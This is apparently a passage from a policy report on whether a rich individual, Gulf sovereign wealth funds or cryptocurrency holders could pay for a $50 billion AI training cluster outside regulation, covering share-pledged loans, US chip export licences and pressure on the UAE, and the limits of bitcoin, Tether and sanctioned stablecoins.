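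Lenders advance only part of what pledged shares are worth, because the price may fall. Assuming they lent 25 cents per dollar of shares, a $50 billion loan would require $200 billion of shares, about 30% of the 4.77 billion shares. If the share price then halved, he would have to double the number of shares pledged to bring the loan back to 25% of their value. If he could not, he would have to repay part of the loan, or the lenders could sell the shares into a falling market.

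The borrower would also have to deal with the banks he meant to avoid by funding the cluster himself. Few banks would lend one person $50 billion on their own, so several would have to agree. Each would check his identity and the sanctions lists. An American bank must also get a signed statement of the loan's purpose if it is secured by listed shares. He would have to disclose the cluster in that statement or lie, which could be a crime.

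Even a bank that did not care about AI rules would worry about its collateral. The shares are valuable because SpaceX can launch rockets and sell computing power, and both depend on its relations with the American government. If the founder's cluster caused a conflict with the government, the shares would probably lose value just when the lenders most wanted to sell them. Pledging shares may therefore pay for a lawful cluster, but if the cluster defied regulation, spending the loan on it would make the loan riskier.

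### Those who can pay have a lot to lose

The American companies and people in the table can find $50 billion because they run large businesses in countries with working courts. Governments there could fine them, withdraw their licences, stop buying from them or prosecute their managers. SpaceX gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, to judge from Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and needs a federal licence for every launch.

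Share prices add to the pressure. A fall of less than 6% in SpaceX's shares would cost Musk more than the whole reference cluster would. Mixed results can be enough to cause a fall that large. Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% in a day in October 2026, after a quarter in which its cloud revenue doubled but its cash flow turned negative. Shares in a company openly defying its own government would surely fall further.

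Sanctions might play little part. The main American sanctions law deals with threats from abroad, so it is awkward to use against an American citizen or company. The US government would rarely need it, because it could refuse export licences, go to court and order chipmakers not to supply the site.

Someone rich enough to pay for a cluster without borrowing may not need to defy the rules, because they can help to write them. Musk has been a senior adviser to the US president, a role the prospectus mentions among the risks to investors. A government that depends on SpaceX to reach orbit would also hurt itself by shutting the company down. A rich company could lobby for an exemption, a high threshold or a weak inspector. If it succeeded, its cluster would be legal, banks would have no reason to refuse a loan, and the builder would not have to self-fund.

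Access to a president does not prove control over policy, and several rich companies lobbying against one another may cancel out each other's influence. But the reply does show a limit of financial controls, which can only enforce existing rules. The reply is less convincing when a company breaks a strict rule already in force, because a government that passed such a rule over the industry's objections would probably be willing to enforce it.

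A payer could instead seek protection from a foreign state. An American company that did this would have to abandon most of its customers, staff and data centers, which are the source of its money. It would also have to accept the control that any state protecting it would expect.

### Being able to pay and wanting to

Few of these payers have an obvious motive to fund an illegal cluster. A company that wants to sell AI services needs customers in countries that regulate AI, and those countries could ban a model that came from an illegal cluster. As long as the company can get a lawful cluster on ordinary terms, it has very little commercial reason to use an illegal one.

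If governments capped the size of training runs, a builder that ignored the cap could have a better model than all its competitors, and a stricter cap would increase that advantage. No such cap is in force today, so the absence of rich companies hiding clusters from inspectors now is weak evidence of how they would behave under one. Their response to rules that already cost them a lot of money, such as export controls, would be better evidence.

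A government might want a cluster even without customers, to build a model for its army or intelligence services. It might refuse inspectors simply because it does not trust the country that sends them. Russia has such a motive but lacks the chips. China has the motive, the money and a slowly growing supply of chips, and it is the only payer in the table that passes all four tests.

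## Gulf sovereign wealth funds and Washington's hold over them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The Gulf states' funds invest oil and gas income and hold about $5 trillion in total, according to a Reuters report by Mills, Uppal and Maccioni. The reference cluster would cost 1% of that. But the Gulf's AI projects run mostly on American-designed chips, and much of the funds' wealth is in the United States.

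### What the funds own and could spend quickly

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) is the largest fund in the United Arab Emirates, with $1.1 trillion, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. It keeps at least 32% of its portfolio in shares listed in developed markets, as The National's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme* (2026) reports, and ADIA gives a minimum of 7% for government bonds. It could sell most of these within days or weeks:

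(0.32 + 0.07) × $1.1 trillion ≈ $430 billion

That would pay for more than eight reference clusters. But ADIA's practice is not to invest in the UAE, so paying for a cluster there would be a big change.

Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, has $385 billion. According to Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala’s assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026), only 20% of that is in public markets, which comes to about $77 billion. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets proceeds and deployments in 2025* puts the fund's new investments in 2025 at $39 billion, so a reference cluster would take more than Mubadala normally invests in a year.

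Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had $910 billion in assets in 2025, according to Zawya's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025*. Much of that is in Saudi companies and projects that would be hard to sell quickly, so the fund has far less than $910 billion to spare. Outside estimates put the Qatar Investment Authority's assets above $500 billion, but the fund does not publish how much of that is liquid.

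The funds have kept investing since the war with Iran began in February 2026. In March a Gulf official told Reuters that governments were already reviewing how to use their sovereign wealth, and DW expected more of the money to stay at home (*No more big spenders*, 2026). Yet by October the funds were on course to invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-highest total ever, according to Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026). The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) reports that only Qatar's fund slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter.

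### What they have bought in AI

Abu Dhabi does most of its AI investing through MGX, a fund it conceived in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 and wants to manage more than $100 billion. MGX also joined the $65 billion round Anthropic closed in May, according to Fortune's *Gulf states betting big on AI investment* (2026).

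MGX closed its first fund in July with $49 billion of commitments, according to *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026). That is almost exactly the price of the reference cluster, but investors in such a fund expect it to make many deals. Weeks later MGX and its partners, among them BlackRock's infrastructure arm, bought the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, including its debts.

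The largest domestic project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cost $250 billion at the reference cluster's price, about two-thirds of Mubadala's assets. The campus's first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with American partners.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which PIF set up in 2025. In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. That is more than the reference cluster would hold. Humain is also working with Elon Musk's xAI on a 500-megawatt site. In Qatar, a subsidiary of the wealth fund announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025.

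Yu points out that paying for a data center does not give an investor control over what happens inside it. MGX's shares in Anthropic and Aligned give it a claim on their profits, but the two companies' American sites remain under American law however much Gulf money goes into them. Only clusters in the Gulf could end up outside regulation, and building them requires chips.

### Chip licences from May 2025 to late 2026

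In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for exporting up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to the UAE. G42 was to get 20% of them, and American companies' data centers in the UAE were to get most of the rest. The UAE promised to invest as much in AI in the United States as at home, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

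Approvals and deliveries came much more slowly:

| Date | Event | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US–UAE framework | up to 500,000 a year |
| November 2025 | Washington approves exports to G42 and Humain | up to 35,000 GB300s for each company |
| May 2026 | first batch reaches the UAE | unpublished |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and eight American companies stop needing licences | no number in the rule |
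| October 2026 | Humain and Nvidia announce a programme of up to 84 megawatts | about 27,000 |

The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are about 7% of what the reference cluster needs. Even if G42 received its full share under the framework, 100,000 chips a year, it would need almost five years to fill one such cluster.

The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), was much more generous, but only to the buyers it names. UAE government agencies can receive AI chips without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains that this does not extend to state-owned corporations, so Mubadala would have to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval until 6 April 2027, and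 to keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no equivalent rule, so buyers there still need licences. The president's generosity also may not last. Jensen Huang's fall at Nvidia in November 2026 gave members of Congress a new argument for adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. Hancock quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to watch more closely who uses the chips.

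### Washington's other means of pressure

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can block foreigners from buying into American companies or attach conditions. Its review of G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras delayed Cerebras' stock market listing until CFIUS cleared the stake in March 2025. Two months later the Treasury announced a faster process for trusted foreign investors, which the UAE had reportedly lobbied for. CFIUS has no power over a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but it could make the funds' next American purchase slow and uncertain.

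The US government could also freeze the funds' assets, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves. ADIA keeps 45% to 60% of its portfolio in North America, or roughly $495 billion to $660 billion. Outside managers run 37% of the portfolio, and any that do business in the United States would have to obey a freeze. If Europe joined the freeze, ADIA might be left with access to as little as 15% of its money, its combined minimum allocation to emerging markets and developed Asia. That would still be $165 billion, enough for three reference clusters.

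Washington froze Kuwait's assets in 1990, but only to keep them from the Iraqi invaders. It does not seem to have frozen a Gulf ally's wealth fund to pressure that ally. Doing so would frighten other governments that invest in the United States and hurt American companies that rely on Gulf money. But the funds would find it hard to move their money out of the United States before a freeze. The Times Kuwait's *25 billion surge Gulf sovereign funds defy conflict pressures in Q1 2026* argues that few other markets can absorb investments on this scale.

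The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar also fix their currencies to the dollar. To hold the rate, their central banks need dollars and American banks that will handle them. Cutting off a Gulf central bank could break the peg and raise import prices for millions of people, so the threat suits a much more serious dispute than one over a data center. Washington has not used it, but has sanctioned individual companies in the UAE over trade with Iran and Russia.

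Defence is a more practical source of pressure. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because of American conditions on Huawei's equipment in its phone networks. Relations have since improved, and the United States made the UAE a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024. Iran's attacks on the Gulf have made American missile defences more valuable to the UAE, but Washington also has more use for the UAE as a partner. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

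### What G42 gave up

G42 had close ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and American officials once considered putting it on the Entity List. To win Microsoft's investment, G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on the board. It also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

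These concessions did not bring chips quickly. Five months after the deal, Transformer reported that Microsoft still lacked licences for some of the components. G42 received its own approval in November 2025, and the framework's first chips arrived six months later.

Washington kept asking for more, and by February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules. At a meeting in March, the United States reaffirmed the UAE's access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

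G42 may now also give up its independence. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment and has made no final decision. It already has a large presence in the United States and lists sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York.

It is less clear how much Abu Dhabi gave up in China. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, cites press accounts that G42's Chinese holdings went to another Abu Dhabi investment firm. If so, G42 cut its own ties to China, but the emirate kept the investments. G42 satisfied Washington by changing its equipment, its auditors and perhaps its owners, and the emirate's wider relations with China seem to have mattered less.

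For Washington, a weakness of the July rule is that it sets no limit on how many chips G42 may buy before April 2027. Supplies are short, however, and rules on how G42 uses the chips still apply. If the approval lapsed, chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running until G42 needed new ones.

### Does the Gulf need Washington more than Washington needs the Gulf?

On one reading, the Gulf has the money but can do little without American hardware and consent. G42's history supports this. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but its leading AI company still has permission to buy chips for only nine months. Humain has announced plans for 600,000 chips but had approval for 35,000 in 2025.

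The other reading is that Washington has come to rely on Gulf capital and is slow to refuse. Gulf funds sent almost half of their investment in the first half of 2026 to the United States, including money for Anthropic and xAI, with China a distant second, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). The July rule lists the UAE's investments in American AI among its reasons. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* includes access to Gulf capital among the benefits Washington expects from these deals.

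Private interests may also be involved. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senate Banking Democrats list ten later American decisions that helped the UAE, but the list doesn't prove that the purchase caused any of them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion that it did and told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

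American AI as a whole does not depend on Gulf money. If half of the $136 billion in Gulf investment forecast for 2026 goes to the United States, that is $68 billion across all industries, less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on buildings and equipment. Gulf money matters more to AI labs such as Anthropic, which spend more than they earn.

The second reading explains why Washington approves so much, and the first explains the terms it sets. Each approval for G42 came with more American oversight or an end date. The record therefore shows that Washington is slow to refuse a cluster it can watch. It is little evidence of how Washington would respond to a cluster it couldn't watch, because no Gulf fund has openly tried to build one.

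### A Gulf cluster with Chinese chips

Suppose ADIA dropped its rule against investing at home and paid for a reference cluster in Abu Dhabi that used Huawei chips and had no American partner. It could sell some Asian investments and pay Huawei in yuan, so the payment wouldn't have to pass through New York.

Abu Dhabi would gain a cluster that had no American monitoring system and didn't depend on a permission that expires. It could train models for its own government and decide whether to admit foreign inspectors. It could also point to this alternative the next time Washington asked G42 for a concession.

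But the cluster would be late, because Huawei would need about two and a half years of its planned output to supply it. At the recent pace, the record for the largest data center would grow almost 20-fold in that time. Newer Huawei chips would shorten the wait, but China's own AI companies want those too.

Abu Dhabi could lose far more than the $50 billion it spent. Washington could let G42's approval lapse and stop shipments to the rest of the five-gigawatt campus, so the UAE would have given up several gigawatts of better chips for one gigawatt's worth of slower ones. CFIUS could hold up MGX's American deals. ADIA's banks might refuse to help, because the US government has warned that dealing in Ascend chips can breach its export rules. The harshest response would be secondary sanctions on ADIA, which would put more than $495 billion of its North American assets at risk.

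Even then, Abu Dhabi would lack its own supply of chips. It would have to ask Beijing for replacements every three to five years, as it now asks Washington. The site would also need protection from Iran, which has threatened Stargate UAE, and China has no missile defences in the Gulf to match the American ones.

A fund that cared about returns would therefore stay with American chips. A government might still choose the Chinese cluster if it wanted a model that Washington would never allow, or if it expected Washington to back down. That expectation might be right, because freezing ADIA's assets would also hurt the United States, in the middle of a conflict in which it needs the UAE. Washington would more likely let G42's approval lapse first, or offer better terms to keep Huawei out.

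Abu Dhabi could test Washington's response with a much smaller site that couldn't support frontier training. Matching the computing power of 100 megawatts of Nvidia's GB300s would take about 150,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, a quarter of the company's planned output for 2026, and would cost the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority less than 0.5% of its assets. Washington would have to decide how much of its relationship with the UAE to risk over such a site.

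## Whether cryptocurrency wealth could replace banks

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can hold and send without a bank, using a shared record of payments called a blockchain. All cryptocurrencies were worth about $2.05 trillion on 2 December 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Trading Sessions* (2026). That is 41 times the price of the reference cluster, so a builder that banks refuse to serve might seem able to pay with cryptocurrency instead.

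People who argue that cryptocurrency wealth could replace banks often mix up three kinds of wealth. A crypto fortune is one owner's holding of coins or of shares in a crypto business. A stablecoin issuer sells digital tokens with a fixed value, usually one dollar, and invests the proceeds. A mining company earns new bitcoins by running specialised computers, and owns large sites with cheap electricity.

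### Selling a $50 billion fortune

The largest crypto fortune probably belongs to Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange. Forbes put it at $110 billion in June 2026, an estimate Zhao rejected (IBTimes UK's *Is CZ Really Richer Than Bill Gates?*, 2026). Most of that estimate is a stake in Binance, a private company (IBTimes UK's *Crypto Slump Fails to Stop CZ as Binance Founder Overtakes Bill Gates*, 2026). Zhao says he keeps no cash and holds mostly BNB, Binance's own coin (三立新聞網's *身價3.6兆！他世界第17富 理財原則竟是「不留現金、不買股票」*). It would be hard to raise $50 billion by selling either asset, because private shares have no daily market and other owners of BNB would probably panic if the founder started selling.

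Bitcoin is the easiest cryptocurrency to sell. At the price on 2 December, the reference cluster would cost

$50 billion / $60,185 ≈ 831,000 bitcoins

That is about a third of the 2.47 million bitcoins held at exchanges in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Exchange Holdings Drop by 1,451 BTC in 24-Hour Snapshot* (2026).

Order-book depth is the value of the offers to buy and sell on an exchange that are close to the current price. Basis Desk's *Talos* (2026) summarises research by the trading platform Talos, which found that offers within 1% of bitcoin's price on the major exchanges totalled $72 million on 9 November, about a third below normal. The sale would be almost 700 times as large. A broader measure from the data company Amberdata, taken when a bitcoin cost about $88,000, put the depth at $537 million, and the sale would still be 93 times that.

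New buyers replace those who have already bought, so a patient seller can sell far more than the order book shows. On 30 October, trading in the busiest of the day's three regional sessions came to $1.35 billion, so the whole day's trading was no more than about $4 billion. A seller who accounted for 5% of that would sell $200 million a day and need 250 trading days to sell $50 billion. Reported bitcoin trading volumes vary widely, but even at ten times this volume the sale would take 25 days.

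A dealer who finds large buyers privately can sell faster. In July 2025 the American firm Galaxy Digital announced that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoins, worth over $9 billion, for one early investor, and the price fell only slightly. Funding the reference cluster would require selling ten times as many coins. Many of the big buyers are also part of ordinary finance. Bloomberg's *Bitcoin’s 24/7 Trading Risk Spikes While Wall Street Sleeps* (2026) found that the trading that steadies bitcoin's price increasingly follows American market hours, partly because of exchange-traded funds.

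Waiting to sell is risky too. Bitcoins worth $50 billion on 30 September were worth about $36 billion on 2 December. The builder would have sold some of them before the price fell, but its sales would also have pushed the price down.

A large holder could still pay for a cluster by selling coins over the year or more that construction takes. Doing this secretly would be hard, because anyone can see transfers on the bitcoin blockchain. Bitcoin's anonymous creator is thought to own about 1.1 million coins, worth some $66 billion at December's price. Traders watch those coins closely and would notice the first transfer within minutes.

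### What Tether owns and what it owes

Tether, a company based in El Salvador, issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. Customers give it dollars and receive tokens, which Tether promises to buy back for a dollar each. It invests the dollars mainly in US Treasury bills and keeps the interest, as Fortune explains. The figures below come from 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Tether's accounts for 30 September.

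| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| US Treasury debt, held directly and indirectly | $132.4 billion |
| Gold | $19.1 billion |
| Secured loans | $14.2 billion |
| Bitcoin | $8.4 billion |
| Other assets | about $17.4 billion |
| All assets | $191.5 billion |
| All debts, almost entirely to token holders | $183.5 billion |
| Surplus | $7.95 billion |

Tether's assets would pay for almost four reference clusters, but nearly all of that money belongs in effect to the people who hold its tokens. Tether's own surplus would cover only 16% of the price of one cluster. If Tether spent $50 billion on a cluster, it would have 77 cents of other assets for each dollar it owed. Token holders who doubted they could get their money back from the cluster would rush to cash in their tokens while they could.

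The surplus is also unstable. It fell from $8.23 billion to $4.11 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Tether Q2 2026* (2026). It then nearly doubled in the third quarter. Tether's bitcoins alone lost about $2.3 billion in value between the end of September and 2 December.

Tether earned an operating profit of $4.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to earn the price of the reference cluster, and a year's profit wouldn't cover the annual cost of replacing the chips, even on the cheapest schedule. Tether (2025) reported a profit of more than $10 billion for the same months of 2025, but that probably included gains on its gold and bitcoin, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

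Tether has already put money into AI hardware as the main backer of Northern Data, a German company with about 22,000 Nvidia chips. The video platform Rumble agreed to buy Northern Data in November 2025. The reference cluster would have newer chips, and more than 20 times as many.

Tether could be more useful to a builder as a lender, since it already makes secured loans and bank supervisors do not examine them. Those loans total 28% of the cluster's price. To lend much more, Tether would have to sell Treasury debt, and the US government could stop the sale because an American firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, holds much of that debt for it. Tether's gold is harder for Washington to reach. Roberts (2026) describes about 150 tons of it in a secret Swiss vault. But Switzerland has its own sanctions laws and has joined most of the EU's measures against Russia.

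### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin issuer can block any wallet (a crypto account) that holds its tokens, much as a bank can freeze an account. Since December 2023 Tether has frozen wallets on the US sanctions list, and it also freezes wallets at the request of police. In March 2025 it blocked about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange under American and European sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services.

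A much larger test came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it in roughly 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle, an American company that also issues dollar tokens, froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The amount frozen by Tether soon reached nearly $1.57 billion, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). But the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Nobody could freeze these coins because neither cryptocurrency has an issuer.

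A builder would face the same choice between stablecoins and Bitcoin. Stablecoins hold their value well enough to pay a supplier, but the issuer can freeze them. No issuer can freeze Bitcoin, but its price can fall by a quarter before the supplier delivers.

The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens. An American issuer must also back each token with cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar safe assets, publish its reserves every month, follow anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, and be able to block transactions. A foreign issuer that wants to serve Americans must obey lawful orders to freeze tokens and come from a country with comparable rules.

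More than a fifth of Tether's assets are gold, bitcoin and ordinary secured loans, which do not count as reserves for American issuers under the act. *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* (Daodu, 2026) lists the incoming federal rules among the tests Tether faces. Under the act, an issuer that wants American customers would find it even harder to put their money into a cluster.

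### Miners have the power but not the money

Bitcoin miners spent years looking for sites with cheap electricity, and AI companies now want those sites. Epoch AI explains that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment is worth far more to an AI developer than empty land. A new grid connection can take years, but a miner can shut down its machines and use its existing connection for AI much sooner.

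Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI, because their chips can do only the one calculation that bitcoin requires. The building usually needs better cooling, faster network links and backup power to host AI hardware. A miner therefore helps with part of the reference cluster's $15 billion bill for land, buildings and power, but not with the $35 billion for computing hardware.

Mining doesn't earn enough to pay for the hardware either. The bitcoin system creates about 450 new coins a day. At December's price, miners all over the world together earn

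450 × 365 × $60,185 ≈ $9.9 billion a year

plus small transaction fees. That is a fifth of the cluster's price, before they have paid for any electricity.

The miners that moved into AI borrowed the money instead. These are the three whose sites will house Anthropic's chips:

| Miner | Site | Computing power | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20 billion |
| Cipher | Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
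| Hut 8 | River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |

TeraWulf raised its $3.2 billion in the high-yield bond market, where riskier companies borrow, with Google backing the tenant's lease (Fu, Tipping and Boyer (2026), in *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres*). Cipher also sold bonds, and Hut 8 announced in December 2025 that it expected JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange the finance for its site. Google also backs the leases at the Cipher and Hut 8 sites.

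These conversions suggest that crypto cannot build AI data centers by itself, although some cite them as proof that it can. The miners owned some of the best sites in the industry and still needed $8.2 billion from bond investors and other lenders, as well as a promise from Google, one of the world's richest companies. A miner in Russia, which has a large mining industry, could offer a builder land and electricity beyond Washington's reach, but it would not have Google's promise or the chips.

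### A7A5 moves a lot of money but holds little

A stablecoin whose issuer ignored Western requests would avoid the risk of a freeze. The best-known example is A7A5, a rouble-linked token issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan and backed by deposits at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions. It appeared in early 2025, and the US Treasury says its creators meant it for Garantex customers who had lost money in the freeze.

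The A7A5 tokens in existence in late 2025 were worth about $500 million, or 1% of the reference cluster's price. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion of A7A5 transfers in the token's first year, nearly twice the cluster's price, but that total counts the same money each time it changes hands. If ten companies in turn pass on the same $1 million, the transfers add up to $10 million.

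A7A5 could therefore help a builder that already had roubles to send them abroad, but it would not provide the money, and a bank would still hold the deposits behind the tokens. A chip supplier outside Russia would have little use for a rouble token and would want to exchange it, usually for USDT, which Tether can freeze. The United States sanctioned the companies behind A7A5 in August 2025, and the EU banned dealings in the token two months later, so an exchange that converted it would risk penalties.

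### What North Korea has stolen

North Korea is the strongest example of a government that gets large sums through crypto despite sanctions. The FBI attributes the Bybit theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Estimates of how much the country has stolen in total differ because investigators cover different years and disagree about which thefts to blame on it.

| Who counted | Period | Amount stolen |
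|---|---|---|
| A group of UN member states, in The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025) | January 2024 to September 2025 | $2.8 billion |
| TRM Labs, in The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) | 2017 to April 2026 | over $6 billion |
| U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) | the Binance theft alone | over $6 billion |
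| Chainalysis, in Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* | 2021 to 2026 | over $13 billion |

Even the highest count would cover only about a quarter of the reference cluster's price, and North Korea, which has used stolen funds for its weapons programmes, no longer has most of that money to spend. By 23 November, American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money, leaving about $3.4 billion. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks the hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so North Korea probably receives less than the coins' full value.

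The thefts matter more for a smaller cluster. The full $6.36 billion stolen would have covered the $5 billion price of a 100-megawatt site. The amount left after the freezes would pay for about 70 megawatts at the same prices, assuming the launderers took no cut and North Korea could find someone to sell it the chips.

The thefts also show that anti-money-laundering checks at crypto exchanges often fail. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who launders crypto for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. It also traced more than $700,000 from accounts at Coinbase, a large American exchange, to an address that the US Treasury links to a launderer for a Mexican drug cartel. But a $2.2 billion payment for chips would be about 3,000 times that sum and far easier to notice.

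### Would the sellers take crypto?

A frontier cluster's suppliers normally set their prices in dollars or a local currency. There is no well-known case of a chipmaker, builder or power company accepting crypto for a project close to this size. Any that did would have to exchange most of it for ordinary currency to pay wages, taxes and their own suppliers, few of whom would accept bitcoin.

Suppliers paid in bitcoin would also bear the risk of a fall in its price. A server maker that took $2.2 billion in bitcoin on 13 November and kept it until 2 December would have lost about $265 million. A stablecoin such as USDT avoids that risk, and $2.2 billion is only about 1% of all USDT. But the whole $35 billion hardware bill would be 19%, and a supplier holding that much would worry that the issuer might freeze it.

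To convert the tokens to dollars, the supplier would have to go to Tether or an exchange, which would send the money through a bank. Both the exchange and the bank have anti-money-laundering (AML) duties, and large exchanges know they can be fined heavily for ignoring them. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American AML and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. A builder that converted the tokens itself before paying would go through the same checks.

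A cryptocurrency owner whose fortune is legal and who is not on a sanctions list could pass banks' checks. The crypto would then work much like any other wealth, but it would not help the owner avoid banks. It would not replace an export licence either, because American chip export rules apply however the buyer pays.

Chinese suppliers are the most likely to sell to a builder under US sanctions. But China's central bank declared crypto payments illegal in 2021, so Huawei would presumably ask for yuan.

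For crypto to replace banks, a supplier with enough competitive chips would have to accept it and be able to spend it without exchanging it for ordinary money. If the supplier wanted bitcoin, the market would have to be deep enough to absorb $50 billion without a crash. If the supplier wanted a stable token, the token's issuer would have to ignore requests to freeze it and keep the reserves where Western governments could not seize them. A7A5 comes closest to that last condition, but its supply would have to grow a hundredfold to match the price of the reference cluster, and someone would first have to deposit the roubles to back the new tokens.
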